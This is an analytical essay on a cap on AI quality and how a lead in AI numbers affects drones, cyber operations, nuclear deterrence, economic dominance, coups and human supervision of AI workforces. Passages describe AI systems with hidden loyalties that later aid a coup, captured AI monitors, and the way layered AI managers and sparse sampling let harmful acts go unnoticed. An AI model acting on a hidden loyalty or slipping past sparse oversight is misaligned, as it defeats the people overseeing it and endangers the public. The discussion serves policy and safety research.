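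Neither law suits missiles or attack drones very well, because they arrive in bursts and a defender can shoot them down. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, uses equations that the naval researcher Wayne Hughes developed for such salvos. Suppose ten launchers fire four missiles each at a group of five ships. Each ship can stop six missiles and sinks after two hits. Ten of the 40 missiles get through, enough to sink all five ships. Seven launchers would fire only 28 missiles, and the ships could stop them all. A modest lead in numbers can therefore make no difference in some salvos and almost completely determine the result in others.

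### How well the laws fit real battles

Lanchester's laws fit real battles badly. The operations researchers Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted the equations to daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes, two large Second World War battles. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well or consistently did better than the others. Robert Helmbold compared battles going back to 1600 and found that the ratio of forces was a poor guide to who won.

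The equations assume that every weapon is in use throughout the battle, that each side's quality never changes, and that nobody retreats or attacks by surprise. They also leave out terrain. In an experiment with two species of ant, complicated terrain favoured strong fighters over large armies, presumably because fewer of the larger army could attack at once. Some analysts compromise by raising numbers to the power of 1.5. Having twice the numbers then offsets an enemy's 2.8-fold advantage in quality, so the larger force in the table would narrowly lose.

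More elaborate models have a similar weakness because they are built on too little evidence about how combat works. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, calls this the "Base of Sand" problem. Lanchester's laws are still useful for finding out what a claim about numbers assumes, but not for predicting who would win a war.

### Making the weapons

Numbers come closest to being enough in weapons production. Binder points out that an automated economy would need no defence workers to build its arsenal, and that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If all of that production went into weapons, a rival would need weapons 16 times as good to match it under the square law, or four times as good under the linear law.

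Ukraine's drone industry shows how fast a determined country can expand production even without such an economy. In late 2024 it could make about four million drones a year. By July 2026 it was making ten million and aiming for 20 million, according to President Zelensky (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Defence ministry figures from October put deliveries at almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). That is a rise of about 270%, rather than the 370% in the headline.

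Both figures come from a government at war, which has reasons to appear strong. Most of these drones are small, and long-range drones are much scarcer. Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Drone use is also high, at around 9,000 of all kinds a day, or over three million a year, according to DroneXL (2025).

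Ukraine expanded its drone production quickly despite having only the world's 57th largest economy. It could do this because drones are a small share of economic output, so a government can move people and parts into the industry from elsewhere. A cap on AI quality wouldn't prevent that shift, and AI workers would make it easier.

The United States has found cheap mass production harder. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) argues that large numbers of cheap unmanned systems could help American forces defeat a more numerous enemy, but it identifies several obstacles. American military drones cost far more than the commercial models that Ukraine adapted, and they often still contain Chinese parts. China's DJI dominates the market for small drones. China also has large ambitions for military AI, though its timetable is slow. Its armed forces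 hope to match or surpass America's by mid-century, according to RAND (2026), a US research organisation.

### Cheap drones against better weapons

For decades the United States relied on a small number of excellent weapons. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) argue in *Stealth and Scale* that this is no longer enough, because the world has entered an era of "precise mass", in which comparatively cheap unmanned weapons are both numerous and accurate. Russia can afford to launch Iranian-designed Shahed drones even if only 10 or 20% succeed, particularly when the missiles that shoot them down cost many times more. Horowitz and Schwartz still want a mix, with cheap drones to overwhelm the defences and stealthy aircraft or submarines to destroy the main target.

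RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. In its central example, described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, 950 simple drones fight 300 jets that are nine times as lethal. Under the square law, the drones win with about 300 surviving, because 950² is 902,500 and 9 × 300² is 810,000.

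The drones might also be the cheaper force. RAND estimates that a Chinese J-20 with a pilot costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s. The drones need no life support or pilot training, and an air force could store them for years like missiles.

But the result depends on the square law. Under the linear law, the jets would win easily, with 194 left. That could happen if the drones arrived a few at a time. If the jets could fire from beyond the drones' range, they might not lose any aircraft. RAND suggests that nine to one is about as large as a quality advantage gets against a capable enemy, based on Germany's first jet fighter and the American Mustang in 1945. One pair of aircraft is weak evidence for a general limit. But a quality cap would make the limit more plausible, because no AI pilot could be much better than the best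 human ones. Each side would then have more reason to compete on numbers.

In ground combat, a large number of cheap weapons can also cost less than a smaller number of better ones. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) compares quadcopters costing about €1,000 with purpose-built munitions costing €35,000. Against a well-defended enemy, it assumes that 19% of quadcopter attacks and 47% of attacks with the better weapon disable an armoured vehicle. An army that wanted to disable 450 vehicles and planned for bad luck would need about 3,200 quadcopters, costing €3.2 million, or just over 1,000 of the better munitions, costing €35.8 million. These probabilities are informed guesses, but moderate errors in them would not close the cost gap.

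The quadcopters' main drawback is that each usually needs its own skilled pilot, and armies run short of pilots. AI workers could fill the gap without being any better than the people they replace. But Davis calculates that a drone carrying a data-centre chip and a spare battery would have power for only about ten seconds of computing. The AI pilot therefore has to stay on the ground, connected by radio, which the enemy can jam, or by fibre-optic cable. A much simpler program on the drone can handle the last part of the flight, and DroneXL mentions Ukrainian targeting modules that cost only $70.

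### Intelligence and staff work

Armed forces collect far more information than their analysts can study. Watching 10,000 video feeds around the clock would take 42,000 people on 40-hour weeks, or 10,000 AI workers. The United States has already used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and prepare strikes in its war on Iran, in which it hit more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

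Large numbers of AIs are enough for watching, translating and scheduling, but they help less when the enemy uses deception. RAND's researchers expect AI to run deception too, by moving decoys, faking radio traffic and timing troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. They add that combining data from many sensors belongs to a class of problems that no known method can always solve quickly. This limit applies to the hardest cases, and approximate answers are often good enough, so a deceiver would have to keep creating hard cases to exploit it.

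China's army already trains troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them, according to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025). Copies of one model are especially vulnerable because a disguise that fools one will probably fool the rest. An army with a million AI analysts might therefore benefit more from running several different models than from adding another million copies of the same one.

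Extra staff officers also can't make up for information that never reaches headquarters. RAND's researchers expect armies to keep giving local commanders a goal and letting them decide how to reach it, because units at the front know things that headquarters doesn't.

### Cyber operations at scale

Breaking into computer systems is partly a search for mistakes, which is easy to divide among many workers. Suppose one AI worker has a 1% chance of finding a usable flaw in a network in a month. If the workers' chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 workers succeeds, and a 99% chance with 500. If they all overlook the same things, 500 may do little better than one. If finding a flaw takes more skill than the cap allows, all 500 will fail.

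Large numbers of AI workers would also change which targets are worth attacking. Skilled hackers are scarce, so a government saves them for valuable targets. If Bloc A assigned 1% of its 80 million AI workers to cyber operations, those 800,000 workers could attack small hospitals, water companies and parts suppliers at the same time. The same share would give Bloc B 200,000. Bloc A's fourfold lead might matter little against any one network, though, because both blocs would have enough workers to find nearly every flaw that workers of that quality can find.

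Defenders can run the same search on their own software. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews the long debate over whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. At present a defender has to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one flaw. RAND's researchers think AI could narrow that gap by writing software with fewer flaws. They warn that defensive AI is also a target, because an attacker who takes over a network's AI monitor could control the network.

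A sudden increase in AI workers would probably help attackers before it helped defenders. Defence is slower because somebody has to install each software repair on every affected machine, and a power station can't restart its controls every day.

Binder reports that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking ability. A strict quality cap at professional level would remove anything such a model can do that a skilled professional can't, but governments could still order ordinary break-ins, and in far greater numbers.

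### Weapons research

Of the routes to military power, the cap slows the development of better weapons most, because that depends on research, and good researchers are hard to replace with many average ones. Weapons also need physical tests, so even if a thousand AI engineers can design a thousand missiles in a week, they still have to wait for a test range.

A larger economy may partly make up for this. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why a country with twice its rival's GDP might have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The figure makes sense as a rough comparison with the past, because output doubles in about 30 years at 2.3% growth, and technology has usually advanced a lot over such a period.

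That reasoning is weak for an economy of capped AI workers, which could double by building more of the same factories, without 30 years of inventions. The Soviet economy was only around half the size of America's, by most estimates, yet Soviet weapons were not generally 30 years behind. A larger economy can fund more research, but a rival can concentrate its spending on weapons and spy on the other side's research.

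### Distance, supply and training

Small drones reach perhaps 20 to 30 kilometres, so a country can't use ten million of them against an enemy across an ocean unless it first ships them within range. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* gives the example of US Marines on a remote island, who might choose expensive munitions over cheap ones because they would have to carry only a third as many. Ukraine can rely on cheap drones partly because it can keep resupplying crews close to the front.

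Soldiers also have to learn new ways of fighting. Davis argues that a large formation attracts drones and artillery long before it reaches the enemy, so troops need to spread out, gather briefly to take an objective and spread out again. Kasapoglu considers the networks that link Ukraine's sensors, weapons and commanders a more important change than the drones. Some doubt that machines will replace large human forces at all. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) attributes the belief that they will largely to Western culture, and predicts that wars between machines will be easier to start and harder to finish.

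AI workers could write training manuals and run exercises, but somebody has to persuade an army to change. The United States used precision weapons very effectively in 1991 and still had a near-monopoly on long-range precision strike nearly two decades later. Horowitz and Schwartz explain that rivals needed a combination of expensive satellites, aircraft and munitions, as well as trained people and a doctrine for using them.

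Cheap weapons are easier to copy. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, attack ships with Iranian drones and make their own versions. Under a quality cap, a military lead might therefore depend less on secrets and more on how many weapons each side can build. A rival can see that capacity but may not be able to match it.

The AI workers are also vulnerable because they run in a limited number of large buildings that need constant power and cooling, while a country's human workers are spread across thousands of towns. If Bloc A ran its 80 million AI workers in 16 equal data centres, it would lose five million workers each time an enemy destroyed one. The loss would do the most damage if those workers were flying drones or planning supplies at the time. Bloc A could spread its chips over more sites and keep spare ones, but its system would then be less efficient. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic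 Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, recommend hardened networks for similar reasons.

### Whether nuclear deterrence survives a lead in numbers

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Nuclear weapons make such a lead hard to get, because a state can threaten a stronger enemy as long as enough of its warheads would survive an attack to destroy cities in return. An enemy with a hundred times as many drones would still face that threat.

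Submarines are central to this argument. Horowitz and Schwartz expect some of them to survive even with sensors everywhere, because precision and mass are useless against a submarine nobody can locate. Suppose a state has four submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one in time. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all four is only 66%. That leaves the attacker with a roughly one-in-three risk of losing dozens of cities, which few leaders would accept.

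A large enough industrial lead might change those odds. The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres. If each sensor could detect a submarine ten kilometres away, a little over a million sensors would cover them, far fewer than the drones Ukraine makes in a year. If each could detect one only a kilometre away, the attacker would need about 115 million. Because a tenfold increase in range cuts the number of sensors needed a hundredfold, a quality cap that slowed sensor research could help protect deterrence. Deep-sea sensors would also be much harder to build, power and communicate with than small drones, and the submarines' owner could destroy some of them or add decoys.

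Missile defence depends on numbers too. Suppose 100 warheads are incoming and each interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping one. With four interceptors for every warhead, there is a 44% chance that none gets through. If the defender buys 200 more interceptors of the same quality, making six for every warhead, the chance rises to 93%. Finding some of the attacker's submarines beforehand would leave fewer warheads to stop.

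This calculation overstates how well the defence would work because it treats every miss as independent. A decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all six. The other state could also add warheads and decoys, or put weapons on vehicles that no missile shield covers. It would probably see a shield of that size being built, which might keep deterrence intact but could also tempt the weaker state to strike before the shield was ready. Deterrence looks likely to survive a several-fold lead in numbers, but is less certain to survive a hundredfold lead held for years.

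Even secure nuclear weapons don't deter every attack. Russia has thousands of them, yet Ukraine, which has none, launches long-range drones at it every day. A bloc with far more AI workers than its rival could still win a conventional war over a third country, or damage the rival's economy with cyberattacks, without pushing anyone to risk a nuclear exchange.

Countries without nuclear weapons might respond by getting them. The Republic of Agora (2025) warns that Poland and Finland could do so if they stopped trusting American protection. A neighbour whose arsenal doubled every year would give them another reason.

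## What a compute lead is worth when quality is equal

A *compute lead* is how much more computing power one actor can use for AI than its rivals. If every side obeys the same quality cap, no side can get ahead by building better AI workers, but the side with more computing power has more workers. A fourfold lead in weapons would probably not overturn nuclear deterrence, but a hundredfold lead held for years might, so it matters a lot whether leads grow.

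### How a lead changes over time

If both blocs in the test case double their AI workers every year, after five years Bloc A has 2.56 billion and Bloc B has 640 million. The ratio is still four to one, but the difference has grown from 60 million workers to 1.9 billion. The ratio matters more when the two sides fight or compete directly, while the difference matters more for jobs of a fixed size, such as covering an ocean with sensors, because Bloc A eventually has enough spare workers to do them.

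The ratio changes only if the two sides' compute grows at different rates, but then it can change quickly. According to an internal OpenAI memo cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025 and OpenAI had 1.9. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If capacity grew as fast as spending, Anthropic would almost catch up within a year.

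A head start also creates a lead. If two economies are the same size and one starts doubling before the other, then by the time the other starts:

ratio of outputs = 2^(head start / doubling time)

| Head start | Doubling every 30 years | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.01 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 years | 1.05 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
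| 5 years | 1.12 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |

At ordinary growth rates, a two-year head start puts the leader about 5% ahead, which hardly anyone would notice. If the economy doubles every year, the same head start gives a fourfold lead, but that lead would take time to appear because an economy can't grow that fast from the start. If the first doubling takes four years, as Binder expects for electricity, the leader is initially ahead by a factor of only 1.4, and the rival has some time to respond. Once both sides grow at the same rate, the ratio stays constant, though it shrinks if the leader runs short of land or minerals first.

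Leads behave very differently when growth accelerates. Tom Davidson's analysis in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses this equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* × *Y*, so an economy four times as large grows four times as fast. Suppose Bloc A's output starts four times as large as Bloc B's, and initially grows at 20% a year while Bloc B's grows at 5%. Bloc A's output is seven times as large as Bloc B's after two and a half years, 16 times after four and 31 times after four and a half. The equation gives Bloc A infinite output at five years, so the equation stops being realistic before then.

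A quality cap makes this runaway lead less likely, because growth accelerates mainly through research, where a cap has the most effect. Even if growth accelerates, the lead widens only if each bloc keeps its discoveries to itself.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could become dominant without attacking anyone if its economy grew much faster than everyone else's. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output doubles its output every year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. Its output starts at a third of everyone else's combined, and must reach three times everyone else's for it to have three-quarters of the total. That is a ninefold change in the ratio, which grows by a factor of 2 / 1.03 each year:

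ln 9 / ln(2 / 1.03) ≈ 3.3 years

The country would pass half of world output after about 20 months and reach 99% after eight and a half years.

This assumes the other countries carry on as before. If they also began doubling every year after a two-year delay, the leader's share would stop rising at 56%.

A share just above half may still be enough to outgrow the rest of the world, according to Forethought. Davidson argues that if growth is accelerating and countries don't trade, the largest economy eventually pulls far ahead of the others. But countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. If the United States had 25% of world output and didn't trade, the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or a group of allies therefore needs to start with more than half of world output.

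Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight would raise the American share from 25% to 73%. The share itself cannot rise eightfold, because it would exceed 100%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

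No country can make everything it needs, so an American government that cut off trade would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. If output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or get better terms by threatening to withdraw.

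Stopping other countries from copying is harder. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When a company sells access to its AI, rivals can train their own models on the answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Davidson also expects AI companies to compete for customers abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI might show a German firm how to build robots in its existing factory, and the robots that built the next generation would then be in Germany.

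A government could forbid such sales, but it would give up income now for a larger share of world output later. Forethought concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Davidson calls the analysis speculative and is least certain about this part.

A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expected much less copying. The commenter argued that once AI did all the sensitive work, no employees would know the secrets and no human spy could join the staff. Even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone, unless others attacked it or refused to trade with it. This argument relies on AI that improves very rapidly and becomes much better than people at computer security. Under a quality cap,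 attackers and defenders would be equally skilled. A cap also gives rivals less to steal, because the leader can't move beyond the permitted quality and rivals need to reach it only once.

Allies might also hesitate to help. If 51 of 100 equal partners can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold the group together, and that a single country can stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

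### When an economic lead becomes decisive

Producing 56% of the world's goods falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom equates with the ability to achieve "complete world domination". The United States had an enormous industrial lead in 1945 and was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not control the Soviet Union.

Bloc A's lead would have to grow 25-fold to go from 4:1 to 100:1. If Bloc A doubled its compute every year and Bloc B didn't grow at all, that would take 4.6 years. If Bloc B doubled every two years, it would take more than nine. Under a quality cap, a lead therefore becomes decisive mainly when something holds the weaker side back for years, such as a blockade, a chip shortage or its own decision to stay out.

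The weaker side could also use force before it fell too far behind. It could bomb data centres, or have hackers disrupt them without declaring war. A state that expects to be helpless in five years has a strong reason to sabotage its rival now, even at considerable risk. Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses, which is reasonable in a study of economics but omits one of the main obstacles to the stronger side extending its lead.

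Unclaimed resources in space might turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Growth on Earth eventually slows, and followers can then catch up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used its lead to claim most of the rest would stay ahead. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of space resources. The technology for claiming these resources is also far off, and a quality cap would probably delay it further.

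### Who has the computing power now

The real gap between the United States and China is about seven to one, wider than the one in the test case. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but thinks it unlikely that they could nearly close the gap with the big American cloud companies.

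One of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The Chinese site, in Inner Mongolia, is owned by Huawei, the country's biggest AI chip developer. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it using satellite images and public records in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI expects 141,000 by early 2028, which is slower than the recent growth in the world's total stock of AI chips.

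Chip counts understate Nvidia's lead over Huawei. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei's 1.5 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, their combined computing power would be about 26 times as great. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Comparing raw computing power may overstate the gap in AI workers, because running agents depends heavily on memory. Huawei's 950DT chip, at an assumed price of $20,000, can move about as much data to and from memory per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300. Huawei's main difficulty is getting enough fast memory. Nvidia has about 73 times as much available to use in 2026, though Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

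China would also suffer more from a crisis in the chip trade. Epoch AI modeled a disruption in Taiwan and a break in US-China trade by tracing chips through input-output tables, the method Binder uses for factories. It found China 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks as the United States. A war over Taiwan could therefore increase America's relative lead even while reducing the number of AI workers on both sides.

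A quality cap would make this gap in computing power matter more. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, and argued that America's real advantage was the total computing power it owned. Under a cap, the two countries' models would match permanently rather than briefly.

Control is also concentrated among companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The owners are not always the users, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use. The five AI developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% and their computing power kept growing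 a third faster than the world's supply, they would use about 80% within five years. This is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly a moderate difference in growth can concentrate control of AI workers in very few companies.

A single company would still find it hard to outgrow the rest of the world. In one of Davidson's calculations, a company with the only leading AI buys $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months before competitors catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive equipment and buildings, so the company would have to double its stock every month to match that in time. At one doubling a year, it would need almost nine years, even if nobody else built anything. Davidson later decided that monthly doubling was more plausible than it had seemed, because the company's AI might by then be far more capable than people, which a quality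 cap would prevent.

### A state behind in AI could lead in industry

A country with fewer AI workers doesn't necessarily have fewer factories. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with a group it calls the G7+ in each layer of the AI industry. It rates the G7+ as dominant in chips, cloud computing, and digital applications and services, and slightly ahead in communications networks. China leads in energy and dominates critical raw materials and connected devices. The two sides are level in AI models.

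China's strengths are close to what robot factories need. Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility that authoritarian governments could lose the race to general AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. Such governments can often hold down consumption and approve building sites quickly. In Binder's estimates, an economy that reinvests nearly everything doubles about every year, while one that reinvests half doubles every 20 months. If both start at the same size, after five years the first has grown to 32 times its original size and the second to eight times, so the country that consumed less would have four times its rival's industrial output.

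A population that can vote might refuse to make that sacrifice. But high investment doesn't guarantee fast growth, because officials can build the wrong things. The Soviet Union invested heavily for decades and its growth still slowed.

A shortage of chips could also hold such a country back. Chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents on top models. If a tenth of those agents were in China, it would have 3 to 17 million, fewer than the roughly 20 million robots that Binder's model produces in its fourth year. Robots doing repetitive jobs could use much smaller models, so China could probably staff its first wave of factories. Without more chips, it would struggle to staff several further doublings.

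A quality cap improves the odds for a country that leads in industry against one that leads in compute. Without the cap, the compute leader might develop AI good enough to design far better robots or find substitutes for scarce materials. Its advantage under the cap is having more AI workers of the same quality, and those workers need the magnets, metals and factories that its rival already has. The compute leader therefore has to use its AI workers to expand physical production before its rival gets enough chips.

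### Rulers who need fewer people

The same machines could make governments less dependent on their citizens. Binder argues that governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped to keep rulers accountable. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and often do. Full automation could put every government in that position.

Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions can survive a government's new source of income. Binder doesn't consider the outcome inevitable either, since machines that make drones can also build houses and hospitals. The danger is greatest where courts and elections are already weak.

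Capping AI quality would do little to prevent a ruler from replacing government workers with AI, because a ruler mostly needs obedient workers rather than brilliant ones. Suppose Bloc A's government relies on five million soldiers, police officers and officials. Around 1.2 million AI workers, or 1.5% of Bloc A's AI workforce, could supply the same hours by working non-stop. The physical jobs would also require robots, so clerks and analysts would become replaceable before soldiers did.

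In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine more sudden seizures of power. In the past, a small group that wanted to take over a country needed help from many people, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. AI workers could remove that obstacle if they were loyal to a president or a company's chief executive instead of to the law. A quality cap would not affect this danger, because the people whose refusal protects a country mostly have ordinary abilities.

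Someone who builds AI systems could also give them a hidden loyalty, so that they work normally for years and then help with a coup. A cap might make this loyalty easier to detect if it came with designs that people can understand, as Conjecture proposes. But copies of one model would share the loyalty, so a single undetected fault could affect an entire army.

The coup report also warns that a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. A quality cap helps most with this risk, since nobody would have a superhuman strategist. But exclusive access to a large number of human-level AIs could still be dangerous. A company with 50 million capable AI workers could plan, spy and persuade on a scale that no political party or army staff could match.

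The report recommends building AI systems that refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent institutions access to the most capable systems. Under a quality cap, sharing access would have to mean sharing computing power, because a parliament with a thousand AI auditors could not keep up with a government that had ten million AI officials, even if each auditor were as capable as each official.

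Whether a country tries to outgrow the rest of the world depends partly on who holds power within it. Forethought notes that a small group that had taken over the United States might both want to outgrow the world and control the economy enough to stop companies from sharing technology. A democracy would find that harder, because companies want foreign customers and many voters would object to making friendly countries poorer.

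### Whether an agreed cap calms the race

An agreed quality cap would probably make the race less frightening without making it much slower. If AI quality is unlimited, a government may fear that its rival will secretly finish a vastly better system next month. Under a cap, the rival can gain only by adding chips, power stations and robots, which take months or years to build. Outsiders can often see these additions, so governments can see a lead coming and have less reason to assume the worst. Epoch AI, for example, looked for moving cooling-tower fans in satellite images to help work out when Huawei's buildings in Horinger began operating.

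But each side would still gain from growing faster than the other. If both blocs reinvest half of their output, both industrial economies are eight times as large after five years. If both reinvest nearly everything, both are 32 times as large and neither has gained on the other. If one reinvests half while its rival reinvests nearly everything, it ends up with a quarter of its rival's output. Binder expects this pressure to make countries reinvest most of what their machines produce. Binder also warns that if the United States gave up automated production and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base.

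This differs from an ordinary arms race because the factories can also make consumer goods. After five years of high investment, both populations could live much better if their governments turned production towards those goods. The governments might not dare to, since whichever bloc did so first would fall behind. A cap could also speed up the race for chips and power, because companies could spend money on them that they can no longer spend on training better models.

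The cap would favour Bloc A, because it rules out the easiest way for Bloc B to overcome Bloc A's fourfold lead. To match Bloc A in numbers, Bloc B would need 60 million more AI workers. At $50,000 for a chip and its share of a data centre, with two agents on each chip, that would cost $1.5 trillion. Secretly making its 20 million workers four times as productive might cost far less and would be much harder to detect by satellite. Bloc B therefore has more reason than Bloc A to break the agreement, or to refuse it unless Bloc A also accepts a limit on numbers.

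## Supervising a workforce much larger than its supervisors

People can supervise AI only if they have time to look at its work, and in a race between the two blocs, the side that spent less time looking would have an advantage. A quality cap should make each piece of work easier to check, but it doesn't limit how much work there is.

### Minutes of attention for each hour of work

The *supervision ratio* is the number of hours of AI work per hour of human supervision. Suppose one person working 40 hours a week supervises ten AI workers that never stop. The AI workers put in 1,680 hours a week, so the ratio is 42, and the person has about 1.4 minutes to supervise each hour of AI work.

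That could be enough if checking is much quicker than doing. The share of the work that a supervisor can review is:

*f* = *v* / *R*

Here *R* is the supervision ratio and *v* is how many hours of AI work a person can check in an hour. Someone who checks work ten times as fast as an AI worker produces it could review 10 / 42, or 24%, of what ten AI workers do. If Bloc A had eight million supervisors for its 80 million AI workers, each supervisor could review that share of their ten workers' output. But if the AI workforce doubled every year and the number of supervisors stayed the same, each supervisor would have 320 AI workers after five years. Supervisors would then have less than three seconds to check each hour of work, enough to review about 0.7% of it.

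Real supervision ratios are still far below 42, but they are rising. OpenAI reported that its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. The figure had reached 5.7 by October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At that ratio, a researcher has at most ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. Some employees had higher ratios by June, when users at the 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. That is more than 7.5 hours of agent work for each hour of an eight-hour day.

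The agents needed a lot of help even at these ratios. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents have since succeeded more often without help, but The Rundown AI notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Researchers still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment.

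A supervisor also has to sleep. *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026) describes one engineer who supervises three shifts of machine work but is awake for only one of them. If the machines do something harmful overnight, the engineer sees it too late to prevent it and can only repair the damage.

### What each layer of managers loses

A supervisor with too many workers can appoint managers. Suppose a person supervises ten AI managers, and each of them supervises ten AI workers. The managers also work non-stop, so each has six minutes to supervise each hour of a worker's work.

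The person is now responsible for 100 AI workers but depends on what the managers report. If each manager condenses ten reports into one of the same length, the person sees a tenth of the detail. With another layer of managers doing the same, the person sees a hundredth.

Warnings can also get lost on the way up. The next table assumes that every supervisor, including the person at the top, has the same chance of recognising a serious problem and either acting on it or passing it on.

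| Layers of AI managers | AI workers | Supervision ratio for the person | Problems that reach the person and get noticed, at 90% per supervisor | At 70% per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 42 | 90% | 70% |
| 1 | 100 | 420 | 81% | 49% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 4,200 | 73% | 34% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 42,000 | 66% | 24% |
| 7 | 100 million | 420 million | 43% | 6% |

Many problems don't need to reach the top. A manager can correct a bad calculation, for example, without telling anyone. The losses matter most when a problem requires a decision that only a person should make, or when the managers have the same fault as the workers.

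Human managers would keep people closer to the work. If each had ten subordinates, about 8.9 million people in eight layers could supervise Bloc A's 80 million AI workers. A large bloc could find that many people, though they would need to understand the work they were checking. But nine-tenths of them would be in the bottom layer, where each would have 1.4 minutes for every hour of AI work. Adding layers would help people coordinate supervision but wouldn't increase that time.

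### What a sample can find

When supervisors can't read everything, they can check a random sample. The chance of catching a fault at least once is:

1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)^*k*

Here *f* is the share of work reviewed, *d* is the chance that a reviewer notices the fault in work they check, and *k* is how many times the fault occurs. If reviewers check 1% of the work and notice 80% of the faults they see, they have a 0.8% chance of catching any one occurrence. They would almost certainly miss a single harmful act. If the same fault occurs 500 times, they have a 98% chance of catching it at least once.

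| Times the fault occurs | 1% reviewed | 10% reviewed | Everything reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 8% | 80% |
| 10 | 8% | 57% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 55% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 500 | 98% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

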